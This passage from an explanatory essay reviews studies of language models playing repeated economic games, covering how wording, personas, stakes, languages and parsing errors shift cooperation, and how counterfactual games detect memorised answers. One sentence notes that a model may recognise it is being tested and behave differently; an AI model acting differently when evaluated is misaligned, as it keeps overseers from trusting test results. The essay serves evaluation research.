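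The same data suggest that GPT-4 isn't the only unforgiving model. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 percent of the time when its partner had cooperated in the previous round, but only 4.5 percent of the time when its partner had defected. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 84 and 0.3 percent. But these rates combine all partners, including a program that always defects, and cooperating with it would be pointless rather than forgiving. A partner that defects once and then cooperates, like the one in the Tübingen experiment, is a better test of forgiveness.

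### Failing to take turns in the Battle of the Sexes

For the Battle of the Sexes, Akata and colleagues used a couple choosing between football and ballet. The prompts again showed only F and J:

| | Player 2 picks football | Player 2 picks ballet |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 picks football** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 picks ballet** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

People who play this game repeatedly often come to alternate between the two options. Alternation is then a convention, a pattern that each player follows because they expect the other to follow it. Neither gains by breaking it, since a player who picks their own favourite out of turn gets 0 points instead of 7. Over ten rounds, alternating earns each player 85 points. The payoffs don't determine whose favourite comes first, so the players have to settle that through their early moves.

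The researchers paired GPT-4 with a program that alternated between the two options, starting with the one GPT-4 preferred. GPT-4 could have earned 85 points by alternating too, but it picked its preferred option in all ten rounds, matched the program in only five, and earned 50. An agent that cared only about its own points would have alternated, so selfishness doesn't explain GPT-4's choices.

GPT-4 could predict the pattern. When the researchers asked it to predict the program's next move during play, its predictions were correct from round 5 onward. When they presented the same match as one between two other players, its predictions were correct from round 3. They then asked GPT-4 to predict the other player's move before choosing its own, a method they call social chain-of-thought prompting, and it began to alternate in round 5.

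The table below compares these matches with some other ways the game could go. GPT-4 is Player 1 in the two matches that involve it, and the points are calculated from the choices that Akata and colleagues report.

| Ten rounds of the Battle of the Sexes | Player 1 | Player 2 | Joint total | Rounds matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both alternate from the start | 85 | 85 | 170 | 10 |
| Player 2 always yields | 100 | 70 | 170 | 10 |
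| GPT-4 and the alternating program | 50 | 35 | 85 | 5 |
| GPT-4 predicting first, and the alternating program | 71 | 65 | 136 | 8 |
| Both insist on their own favourite | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The improvement suggests that GPT-4's original failure came more from the test format than from an unwillingness to share. It had to answer in one token, which left no room to work out what the other player would do before choosing. Cera Palatsi and colleagues found something similar when they asked Llama for single letters. Even without the extra step, GPT-4 could give way, switching to ballet in six of ten rounds against a program that always chose ballet. Calling GPT-4 stubborn would describe its moves accurately but might be wrong about what it would do if allowed to reason first.

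### GPT-4 against people

For the published version, Akata and colleagues also had 195 people play both games against GPT-4, for ten rounds each. One group played against the ordinary model and the other against the version that predicted its partner's move before choosing its own. Participants had to pass a comprehension test, and they earned a bonus of one cent per point. They knew their partner might be a person or a machine, and after each game they guessed which it had been.

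In the Battle of the Sexes, participants matched more often with the version of GPT-4 that predicted first, and they also scored more points. The two sides may have taken turns, but matches and participants' scores could also have risen because GPT-4 gave way more often. A tester would need to look at who got their favourite in each round to tell which happened.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, participants and GPT-4 cooperated with each other slightly more often when GPT-4 predicted the participant's move before choosing its own. Participants' average scores didn't detectably change, so scores alone would not have revealed the increase in cooperation. Participants were also more likely to think they were playing a human when GPT-4 predicted first.

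The experiment supports the prediction step as a practical improvement, at least for this model in these two games. It also makes it harder to treat "GPT-4's cooperativeness" as a fixed trait, because the two groups played the same model under the same rules and differed only in the question the model had to answer before moving. A developer who deploys the model with different prompts therefore can't assume that either group's score still applies.

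### What the usual measures leave out

In the Battle of the Sexes, the players match in every round and earn a joint total of 170 whether one player always yields or the two take turns. Neither the joint payoff nor the coordination rate (the share of rounds in which the players match) can therefore show that one player always got their way. An individual payoff score does differ between the two cases, but it is a poor measure of fairness because a player who always gets their way scores 100 percent of the maximum, while a player who takes turns scores 85 percent.

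GPT-4's lower score in the biased family than in the win-win family is partly a result of the games and only partly of how it played them. In the Battle of the Sexes, a biased game, only one player can get their favourite outcome in any round, so even a pair that coordinates perfectly averages 85 percent. In a win-win game, both players can reach the maximum together.

A tester could add a measure of equality, such as the gap between the two players' totals, but it is only informative alongside the joint payoff. In the Battle of the Sexes, the gap is 30 points when one player always yields and zero when they alternate. But it's also zero when both insist on their own favourite and earn nothing, or when both defect throughout a Prisoner's Dilemma.

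Even together, these two measures can barely distinguish players who take turns exploiting each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma from players who cooperate until near the end. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, players who take turns exploiting each other for ten rounds have equal totals and a joint payoff of 50, compared with 60 for steady cooperation. Two players who cooperate for eight rounds and then both defect for two finish with 26 points each, or 52 together.

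A separate problem is that the cooperation rate ignores what the partner did. An agent that cooperates ten times with a partner that defects ten times has a perfect rate and no points. This may look generous when the agent is spending its own play money, but if it's negotiating for a customer, the customer loses money and may reasonably call it a failure.

None of these measures reveals a motive. For example, GPT-4 gave up 20 points by cooperating with the program that always cooperated. It may have been returning kindness, or it may not have known that the program would never retaliate. The second explanation has some support, because GPT-4 defected from the start when the researchers told it that its partner would cooperate after one defection. But that partner was also going to defect first, so the comparison isn't clean. A cleaner test would tell GPT-4 that its partner will cooperate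 whatever GPT-4 does, and see whether it still gives up the extra points.

In the Battle of the Sexes, even perfect alternation doesn't show whether a player is fair-minded or selfish. The player may alternate because both should get a turn, or only because 7 points are better than none. All of these measures also cover only the two players, so they don't capture harm to anyone outside the game.

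### Later tests of the Battle of the Sexes

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *FAIRGAME*, used the same payoffs of 10 and 7 to test four models in five languages. FAIRGAME is software for running games between language models under many conditions. The researchers gave each agent a "cooperative" or "selfish" personality and had each pair play ten rounds. On average, all four models coordinated better as the rounds went on. By the end, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched its partner almost every time, a GPT-4 model did so moderately often, Mistral Large did so less often, and Llama 3.1 405B was still largely uncoordinated.

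In the Battle of the Sexes, agents instructed to be selfish coordinated far less and earned less. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same instruction let them exploit cooperative agents. Selfishness would therefore lower an agent's payoff score in one game and raise it in the other, so an average over both could hide its effects.

Buscemi and colleagues counted the rounds in which the two agents chose the same option. A pair that always chose one player's favourite would score as well as a pair that took turns. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's near-perfect result therefore shows that it coordinated, but not that it shared the benefits.

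*Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), a follow-up to FAIRGAME, let agents send each other messages. Communication consistently helped in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the repeated Battle of the Sexes, however, coordination with messages improved only slightly over the rounds and stayed lower than without them. This second finding is tentative because results varied widely between models and languages, and the researchers ran fewer matches of this game to save computing costs.

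Affonso's 25 models had coordination rates between 0.62 and 0.85, a much narrower range than for cooperation. These rates are weak evidence of how the models play the Battle of the Sexes, because they combine it with other games, including matching pennies. In matching pennies, one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ, so a high rate of matching means that one player is losing.

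Players cannot alternate when the game lasts only one round. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on this version. Two copies of a model played each other without communicating, and each knew that the other was the same model. The researchers compared the pair's joint payoff with the expected joint payoff in the game's mixed equilibrium, in which each player randomises.

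The researchers' example uses payoffs of 3 and 2 instead of 10 and 7. Randomising gives each player an average of 1.2, or 2.4 together, while matching gives them 5 together. Their scale scores 2.4 as 0, the best joint payoff of 5 as 1, and the worst, from never matching, as −1. A pair that averaged 3.7 points together would score 0.5.

Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, the two most advanced models in the test, beat the benchmark in most types of game. GPT-5.6 Luna was weaker in the Battle of the Sexes than in most others, scoring somewhere between 0.47 and 0.60. Several smaller models did much worse than random play. Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88, so its two copies rarely matched.

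Being identical can make the Battle of the Sexes harder for two copies of a model. If one copy insists on its own favourite, the other is likely to do the same, and they fail to match. They also fail to match if each chooses the other's favourite. To match, they need a rule that treats them differently, such as both choosing Player 1's favourite. Thinking alike is an advantage in games where the players only need to pick the same thing and have no conflicting preferences.

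A pair that follows such a rule gets a perfect score on Sinishaw and colleagues' benchmark, although Player 2 always earns less. In a single round this isn't a sign of unfairness, because one player has to get the smaller payoff. But if the same two agents kept using the rule for ten rounds with the Tübingen payoffs, Player 1 would collect 100 points and Player 2 only 70. The benchmark can't show whether a model that coordinates well in one round would start taking turns if the game were repeated.

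Testers also need to be careful when a model does alternate. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reports ten-round games between agents built on Qwen and Granite, two families of open models. Across four games, 91.5 percent of the Qwen agents and 83.2 percent of the Granite agents switched options after every round. They did so even in the Harmony Game, where cooperating is always the better choice and there's no reason to take turns. In 591 of 600 Harmony matches between Qwen agents, both players alternated throughout.

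In the Battle of the Sexes, two agents with this habit would earn 85 points each if they started on the same option and nothing if they started on different ones. The first pair would appear perfectly fair on every measure discussed here. A tester can distinguish the habit from real turn-taking by having the same agents play the Harmony Game, or by pairing them with a partner that changes its pattern halfway through. An agent that is really taking turns should notice the change and adjust.

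## The same payoffs described in different words

The researchers in Tübingen gave GPT-4's options neutral labels, but outside the laboratory an agent usually gets its task in ordinary language, with a setting, a counterpart and a purpose. This wording and story are the game's framing. If an agent's choices change with the framing while the payoffs stay the same, a tester who has tried only one version of the prompt can't tell how cooperative the agent is in general.

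### Business partners and friends

Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, combined four games with five social settings to find out which mattered more to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMa-2. The first part of each prompt gave the model a role in one of these settings:

- a summit between two heads of state
- a meeting between the chief executives of two firms
- a conference at which leaders of two companies make a joint commitment on environmental regulation
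- a talk between two members of a team who are competing for a promotion
- a chat between two friends who are trying to reach a compromise

The second part gave the payoffs. The four games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt, the Harmony Game and Snowdrift. In Snowdrift, joint defection is the worst outcome for both players, so a player does best by defecting against a cooperator and cooperating with a defector. Each model played every combination of game and setting 300 times, making 6,000 choices in total.

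Lorè and Heydari published their cooperation rates as charts, without the data for individual runs. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, reconstructed the rates for the business meeting and the chat between friends from those charts, so the figures below are approximate. In each cell, the first figure is the cooperation rate in the business setting and the second is the rate among friends:

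| Game | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | LLaMa-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 9% → 32% | 0% → 99% | 3% → 91% |
| Snowdrift | 13% → 34% | 0% → 99% | 14% → 93% |
| Stag Hunt | 17% → 34% | 82% → 100% | 57% → 100% |
| Harmony Game | 19% → 43% | 100% → 100% | 86% → 100% |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, as the table shows, GPT-4 never cooperated as a chief executive and almost always cooperated as a friend. But only the friend setting overrode the payoffs. In the other four settings, GPT-4 mostly cooperated in the Stag Hunt and the Harmony Game and mostly defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Snowdrift. This fits Lorè and Heydari's statistical analysis, which found that the game influenced GPT-4's choices more than the setting did, whereas the setting mattered more for GPT-3.5. Averaging over the settings would hide this pattern, because a model that cooperates 0 percent of the time in four settings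 and 99 percent in the fifth averages about 20 percent, a rate it shows in none of them.

It's less clear why friendship had such a strong effect. In its written reasons, GPT-4 put the friends' long-term relationship ahead of the immediate payoff, even though the game was described as a single encounter. It may have treated the encounter as one in a series, or it may have interpreted the rules correctly and given weight to the friend's points. The prompt also said the friends were looking for a compromise, so it suggested a goal as well as a relationship. The models had little room to reason before choosing, since Lorè and Heydari limited replies to 50 tokens for the OpenAI models and 8 for LLaMa-2.

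People respond to framing too, as the Community Game experiment showed. GPT-4's shift was much larger than theirs, but Lorè and Heydari changed the whole situation, not just the game's name, so we can't conclude that GPT-4 is more suggestible than people.

### Prose, bullet points and tables

A player might have good reason to treat a friend differently from a business rival, but it's hard to see why it should treat a partner differently because the instructions came as a list. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested for sensitivity to such details with what they call a robustness audit, changing one detail of an experiment at a time and checking whether the result holds. They used a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and ran each condition 30 times with each of four models.

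Ye and colleagues varied the format of the persona, a short description of the character the model should play. It described a strategic participant who wants to maximize its long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit in the other player's behavior. They wrote it as plain prose, as a bullet list and as a small table. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated 98 percent of the time with the prose version, 23 percent with the bullet list and 97 percent with the table. The gap between prose and bullets was 75.2 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 62 to 88). Switching from prose to bullets also lowered each player's average payoff by 1.48 points per round, about half the payoff from steady cooperation.

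The three versions don't match word for word. The bullet list, for instance, ends with a separate instruction to stay strategic and competitive, which the prose version includes in a longer sentence. But the table has the same separate instruction, and GPT-5.2 cooperated almost as much with the table as with the prose, so that instruction alone can't explain why cooperation collapsed with the bullet list.

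The researchers also described the game in three ways. The standard description called it a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and named the actions "cooperate" and "defect". A moral version presented the choice as one between cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person for personal gain, and a third version presented it in terms of risk. The researchers also showed the model the record of earlier rounds as either a table or sentences, with or without summary statistics.

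The table below gives the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions when two copies of a model played each other. An asterisk marks differences that were not statistically significant.

| Model | Change in persona format | Change in wording of the game | Change in record of earlier rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.2 points | 19.3 points | 6.2 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.7 points | 3.3 points | 2.7 points* |
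| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0 points | 9.0 points* | 13.8 points* |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7.7 points | 8.8 points | 1.0 point* |

The moral wording had a less consistent effect than the persona format. It raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19 points over the standard wording, but Gemini's fell by 9 points, a change small enough to be chance.

The risk version shows how hard it is to reword a game without changing its meaning. It described cooperating as "safer but vulnerable" and defecting as "riskier". But with these payoffs, a player who cooperates can end up with nothing, while a player who defects always gets at least 1 point, so defecting is the safer choice in any ordinary sense. A model that responded to this wording might have been following a misleading hint, not just reacting to a change of tone.

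In an earlier paper on the same kind of experiment, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) reported that the same change moved one model's cooperation by 76 points and another's by only 1. They concluded that testers have to check each model separately, because they can't learn from one model which details matter for the next.

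### When two models play each other

An agent's partner can make a wording effect larger or smaller. Suppose a bullet list makes a model slightly more likely to defect. If its partner is a program that always cooperates, the effect stays small. If its partner is another language model, that model may defect in return, and both can then keep defecting for the rest of the game.

Ye and colleagues measured this by comparing two situations. In one, the model played four fixed programs: tit-for-tat, one that chose at random, one that always cooperated and one that always defected. For each program, the researchers calculated how far a change in wording moved the model's cooperation rate, ignoring the direction. The average of the four shifts is S(fixed). In the other situation, two copies of the model played each other, both with the changed wording, and the shift in their cooperation rate is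 S(LLM). The measure of amplification is the difference between the two:

A = S(LLM) − S(fixed)

A positive A means that the wording matters more when two copies of the model meet, and a negative A means that it matters less. These are the results for persona format, in percentage points:

| Model | Change of format | Shift against fixed programs | Shift between two copies | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
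| GPT-5.2 | Prose to bullets | 27 | 75 | +48 |
| GPT-5.2 | Prose to table | 59 | 1 | −58 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Prose to bullets | 32 | 78 | +46 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Prose to table | 43 | 14 | −29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Prose to bullets | 7 | 36 | +29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Prose to table | 7 | 36 | +29 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Prose to bullets | 10 | 1 | −9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Prose to table | 6 | 8 | +2 (could be chance) |

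In the second row, two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated at almost the same rate whether the payoffs were in prose or a table, so a tester who ran the model only against itself would have concluded that the format didn't matter. Against the fixed programs, switching formats changed its cooperation rate by an average of 59 points. The difference may arise because two copies that both start by cooperating never give each other a reason to stop. GPT-4's unbroken cooperation with its own copy in the Tübingen experiment fits this explanation.

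Some of the amplification may come from how Ye and colleagues calculated the average. A model has little reason to cooperate with a program that always defects, whatever the wording, so including that program in the average would lower S(fixed). The measure is still useful because it shows that the effect of wording depends on the opponent as well as the model. A developer who has tested an agent against simple programs can't assume that it will be equally stable against other agents.

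### Larger stakes and other languages

Multiplying every payoff by ten doesn't change which action is better, so a player who responds only to the structure of the game should play the same way. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested this with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. Their Prisoner's Dilemma used penalties, which the agents had to keep as low as possible:

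| The agent's own penalty | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2 | 10 |
| **Agent defects** | 0 | 6 |

The researchers multiplied these numbers by 0.1, 1 or 10 and wrote the prompts in English, French, Arabic, Mandarin Chinese and Vietnamese. They also told each agent to be either cooperative or selfish. The agents played 1,800 games and knew that each lasted ten rounds.

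Averaged across languages, all three models cooperated more at normal and high stakes than at low stakes, though Mistral hardly changed. Claude's cooperation rate rose by about 25 percentage points from low to normal stakes. The share of GPT-4o agents whose moves matched a rule of always defecting fell from about 49 percent at low stakes to 21 percent at high stakes.

A fixed liking for cooperation would produce the opposite result. An agent that cooperates with a cooperating partner accepts an extra penalty of 0.2 at low stakes and 20 at high stakes. If it values being kind equally in both cases, it should stop cooperating when the penalty becomes large enough. The Japanese students who played Prisoner's Dilemmas for money did behave this way. Huynh and colleagues also calculated that in a population where players imitate successful strategies, nearly everyone would end up defecting at high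 stakes, because larger payoff differences make imitation more reliable.

The researchers attribute the models' behavior to training that encourages helpfulness and to human patterns of reasoning in the training text. They didn't compare models with and without such training, so this is a guess. The models may also treat a penalty of 0.2 as negligible. The overall effect was modest. In one statistical test, stakes accounted for only 2.5 percent of the variation in the agents' strategies. Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that their tests treated two agents in the same game as independent, although each reacted to the other.

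Language made a difference of similar size. A classifier sorted the agents' moves into four strategies: always cooperating, always defecting, tit-for-tat, and "win-stay, lose-shift", which repeats a move after a good outcome and changes it after a bad one. About 60 percent of agents in the Arabic and Chinese games always cooperated or always defected, compared with 50 to 53 percent in the other languages. The share that always defected ranged from 22 percent in English to 30 percent in Arabic, and across models from 19 percent for Claude to 32 percent for GPT-4o.

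Native speakers translated the prompts, and the researchers checked the translations by having them translated back into the original language. That makes gross mistranslation unlikely, but two faithful translations can still differ in tone. Huynh and colleagues describe the differences between languages as cultural priming. This would be more convincing if they had also tested several translations into the same language, to see how much results differ between two Arabic prompts before comparing Arabic with English.

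A description can also mislead the reader. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report from the same team, gives the same numbers but calls them payoffs, with more being better, and keeps the same labels for the two actions. Read that way, "cooperating" earns more whatever the other agent does (2 instead of 0, or 10 instead of 6), and both players do better if both "defect", so the labels are the wrong way round. If the models in the earlier experiment saw penalties, as they did in the later one, only the description was wrong. If they saw points to collect, the reported cooperation rates are really defection rates.

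### Answers that the models never gave

A large difference in results between two prompts can also come from the software that records the answers. Ye and colleagues' program recorded a defection whenever it couldn't read a model's reply after one retry. If one persona format led to more unreadable replies, the model would look less cooperative without having chosen to defect. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) found in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* that such substitutions had badly distorted their own benchmark.

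The benchmark covered 1,855 interactions among seven models, in four games and an auction. After publishing a first set of results, Pechon-Elkins and Chun checked them against the raw transcripts. They had limited each answer to 1,024 tokens. Some models reason at length before they answer, in text the tester doesn't see, and these often used up all their tokens and returned nothing or only a fragment. The software then filled in a fixed move and recorded it as the model's choice.

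In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, empty answers were recorded as defection. They made up 78 percent of the moves recorded for Kimi K2, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In the first release, Pechon-Elkins and Chun claimed that Kimi K2 timed its defections strategically, but they have withdrawn that claim. Across all models, cooperation stayed between 89 and 95 percent among the answers actually given. When empty answers were counted as defections, it fell from 90 percent in the first two rounds to 76 percent in the last five, which looks like trust breaking down.

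When a model failed to give a usable answer in the auction, the software filled in the equilibrium bid. Kimi K2 failed 89 percent of the time, so it looked like an almost perfect bidder.

A second error concerned the standard for judging the models in a bluffing game. Each player draws a private number from 1 to 6 and claims to have that number or a higher one. The higher claim earns 3 points. Players also decide which claims to challenge. A player who catches a bluff takes 4 points from the bluffer, while a player who challenges an honest claim loses 2 points to the accused.

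If a share p of claims are bluffs, a challenge earns 4p − 2(1 − p) points on average, which is zero when p is one third. In the equilibrium that Pechon-Elkins and Chun calculated, players who draw a 1 or a 2 always bluff and all others are honest. The bluffers spread their claims so that a third of the claims at each level from 3 to 6 are false, so challenging gains nothing on average. Overall, a third of players bluff, and among players who drew 1, 2 or 3, two thirds do.

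The first release used 0.340 as the target for players with these low numbers, and the researchers reported that the models' bluffing converged to within 4 percent of it. Two unrelated errors produced this apparent match with theory. The target came from a simplified set of payoffs that the models never played for, and the recorded rate of 0.344 included filled-in moves, which never bluff and so pulled the rate down. The models' real answers gave a rate of 0.52 in the last two rounds, against a correct target of 0.67.

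The correction also reversed a result about framing. Pechon-Elkins and Chun had described the bluffing game to GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 in three ways: the original story, a formal description, and a minimal list of payoffs. The first release reported that neither model ever bluffed with the formal or minimal version. In fact, the logs for those versions lacked a field that the analysis program needed, and the program reported the missing data as zero. These are the corrected rates for players with low numbers:

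| Model | Original story | Formal description | Payoffs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Rewording the game made GPT-4o-mini bluff about eight times as often and left Claude Haiku's rate almost unchanged. Pechon-Elkins and Chun are cautious about the cause, because only the original version used the word "bluff", and the two others displayed the range of claims a player could make each round, which may have drawn attention to the room for exaggeration. They also ran ten games per condition, enough to show the direction of the effect but not to measure its size precisely.

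The false result was easy to believe because other researchers had already found large framing effects. A tester who gets very different results from two prompts should therefore read the models' raw answers before looking for an explanation in the wording.

### Whether framing voids the results

A sceptic could conclude that cooperation rates reflect the prompt rather than the agent. If a bullet list can reduce a model's cooperation from 98 percent to 23 percent, neither number seems to show how cooperative the model is.

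Defenders of the games can answer that what a player owes a partner may rightly depend on context. Most people would give up more for a friend than for a competitor's negotiator, and a purchasing agent that treated every supplier as a friend would cost its client money. Ignoring such differences would make an agent more consistent but not better. On this view, GPT-4's change in behavior between the business meeting and the chat with a friend could be a sign of social understanding.

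This answer works only for changes that bear on what the players owe each other. Ye and colleagues distinguish changes that are relevant to the behavior under study, because they have a counterpart in human life or social theory, from changes that only reflect the experiment's design. Friendship is relevant in this sense but the format of a persona isn't, so context can't justify GPT-5.2's response to bullet points.

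Testers also have to decide in advance which partners deserve more cooperation, since almost any pattern can look reasonable afterwards. GPT-4's results are less impressive by this standard. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it mostly defected both as a chief executive and as an industry leader making a joint environmental commitment, although parties to a commitment arguably owe each other more than rival firms do. It seems to treat friends as a special case rather than adjust its cooperation to how much it owes each partner.

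The agent should also have a good reason for responding to the context. If GPT-4 cooperated with a friend because it wrongly expected to meet them again, it misunderstood the game. A tester could check for this by stating that the friends will never meet again and that nobody else will learn what they did. The tester could also describe each relationship in several ways. The agent's cooperation should then differ clearly more between friends and rivals than between two descriptions of the same friendship.

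Another answer to the sceptic is to treat the variation itself as the result, and Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues propose a robustness score for this. For each game, they find the two framings between which the model's action frequencies differ most. They measure that difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions, and scale it so that 1 means identical behavior under all framings and 0 means that two framings produced entirely different actions. Calculated from rates reconstructed from Lorè and Heydari's charts, GPT-4's scores are about 0.05 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 0.91 in the Stag Hunt and 1 in the Harmony Game.

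A high robustness score isn't necessarily good. GPT-3.5 had the highest average over the four games, at 0.97, compared with 0.73 for LLaMa-2 and 0.65 for GPT-4. (Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues shrank the differences by 30 percent to be cautious, which raises all three scores.) GPT-3.5 scored well because it rarely cooperated in either setting, even in the Harmony Game, where cooperating always earns more. A model that always defected, regardless of the rules, would get a perfect 1. The score should therefore be paired with another measure, such as whether a model's choices change when the payoffs do.

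The choice of framings matters just as much. Because the score depends on the largest difference, adding framings can lower it but never raise it, so a score based on two framings isn't comparable with one based on twenty. Testers need to use framings that reflect how people will actually describe tasks to the agent, and publish them with the score. Results for two settings, read off a chart, are enough to demonstrate the method but not to show how widely a model's behavior varies in use.

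The two defences of the games also conflict. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues count the difference between GPT-4's treatment of friends and executives against the model, but it may count in the model's favor for someone who thinks that context matters morally. Testers can satisfy both by varying the relationship and the wording separately. Suppose that an agent cooperates 85 to 95 percent of the time with friends and 20 to 30 percent of the time with rivals, over twenty wordings of each. Its behavior depends on the relationship and changes little with the wording, so people can argue about whether 20 to 30 percent is too low. If the rates instead range from 5 to 95 percent within each relationship, the agent has no stable behavior to argue about.

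The number of versions a tester should try depends on how the result will be used. Ye and colleagues ask for modest checks when researchers are only exploring an idea, though even then the result shouldn't depend on a single prompt or model. They ask for more checks when researchers claim to know why agents cooperate, and the most when the findings will guide policy. By that standard, a company that wants to know whether an agent will cooperate with its suppliers needs to test it with the instructions, languages and kinds of partner it will encounter.

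## Changed payoffs and renamed actions: testing for remembered games

Testing an agent with many wordings of a game shows how much its choices depend on the words, but not whether it works out those choices from the payoffs. Many textbooks and articles discuss the Prisoner's Dilemma, and a language model trained on them could give the usual answer without using the payoffs. Researchers check for this with counterfactual games, which are familiar games with changed payoffs or action names, and see whether the model follows the new rules.

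A model's training text can affect how it plays a game in several ways. The model may choose an action called "cooperate" because people use that word for something good. It may apply a textbook solution, such as defecting in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, to any game that looks similar. It may also recognise that someone is testing it and behave differently. Renaming the actions removes the word's influence, and changing the payoffs can make the textbook solution wrong, but neither change hides the fact that the game is a test.

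### From the Prisoner's Dilemma to the Stag Hunt

Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made both kinds of change to a Prisoner's Dilemma played over 16 rounds. They turned it into a Stag Hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a hare alone. A hunter who goes after the stag alone comes home with the least. The researchers only had to swap two payoffs, the 4 and the 6:

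| The player's own points | Prisoner's Dilemma: other cooperates | Prisoner's Dilemma: other defects | Stag Hunt: other cooperates | Stag Hunt: other defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 4 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| **Player defects** | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

After the swap, defecting is no longer dominant. The best choice in the Stag Hunt is to match the other player, so joint cooperation and joint defection are both equilibria, and both players prefer joint cooperation. If the other player cooperates with probability q, cooperating earns 1 + 5q points on average and defecting earns 2 + 2q, so cooperating is better whenever q is above one third.

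By the usual definition, joint cooperation is the risk-dominant equilibrium in this game, because a player who thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect expects 3.5 points from cooperating and 3 from defecting. Georgousis and colleagues instead give that label to joint defection, meaning that it is safer, and defecting does guarantee at least 2 points. But since cooperating has the higher expected payoff at even odds, caution does little to justify a model's repeated defection.

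In another version, the researchers kept the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma and only renamed the two actions after the stag and the hare. A fourth version combined the new names with the Stag Hunt payoffs. The new names come from another well-known game, so they aren't neutral. A model that relies on the names should cooperate more in the renamed Prisoner's Dilemma, even though defecting still gives the higher payoff.

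### Points and cooperation rates

The researchers tested six models from 2024 and 2025, two of them both with and without extended reasoning. They told each model to maximise its points. Each played against copies of itself and against four simple programs, and was prompted for a plain answer, step-by-step reasoning or several perspectives. Most pairings played five matches, but those in which the model chose each move by majority vote among several answers played only two.

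Georgousis and colleagues seem to have swapped the captions of two versions of the game. In the results captioned as having only new names, models that cooperated in every round scored 96 points. With the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who always cooperates can earn at most 4 points per round, or 64 in total. In the results captioned as having both new names and new payoffs, two players who always cooperated scored 64 points each, although the Stag Hunt payoffs would give them 96. The table below assigns the results to the payoffs they fit. It shows average points over five matches between two copies of a model with the plain prompt, with the cooperation rate in brackets.

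| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Prisoner's Dilemma, renamed actions | Stag Hunt payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64 (1.0) | 64 (1.0) | 96 (1.0) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64 (1.0) | 64 (1.0) | 96 (1.0) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 64 (1.0) | 64 (1.0) | 96 (1.0) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64 (1.0) | 64 (1.0) | 96 (1.0) |
| Mistral Large | 61 (0.8) | 53 (0.7) | 66 (0.7) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49 (0.6) | 41 (0.3) | 84 (0.8) |
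| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 32 (0.0) | 33 (0.0) | 68 (0.6) |
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 (0.1) | 33 (0.1) | 44 (0.2) |

Georgousis and colleagues take the scores of 96 as a sign that the models in the first four rows responded to the new incentives. But these models cooperated in every round of all three versions. A model that always cooperates with a cooperating partner would get the same scores without using the payoffs.

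The best evidence of attention to payoffs comes from Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking, which the researchers rate as less stable. Averaged over the nine combinations of prompts, it cooperated with its copies in about 12 percent of rounds in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 7 percent when the actions had new names. In the two versions with Stag Hunt payoffs, it cooperated in about 67 and 72 percent of rounds. Its choices changed with the payoffs but hardly at all with the names. Models that always cooperate got high scores, but those scores can't show whether the models attend to payoffs.

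The simple programs make a useful comparison only if they play the same way in both games. Several models cooperated much more with one program under the Stag Hunt payoffs, but that program also cooperated more, so the models may have been returning its cooperation. Another program alternated between defecting and cooperating in both games. A model could earn 64 points against it in the Prisoner's Dilemma by always defecting, and 64 in the Stag Hunt by matching its moves. The models averaged between 52 and 64 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but between 44 and 54 in the Stag Hunt, where cooperating in every round would have earned 56. The Stag Hunt is harder against this program because the best move changes every round, so the low scores may reflect poor prediction as well as a failure to adjust to the new payoffs.

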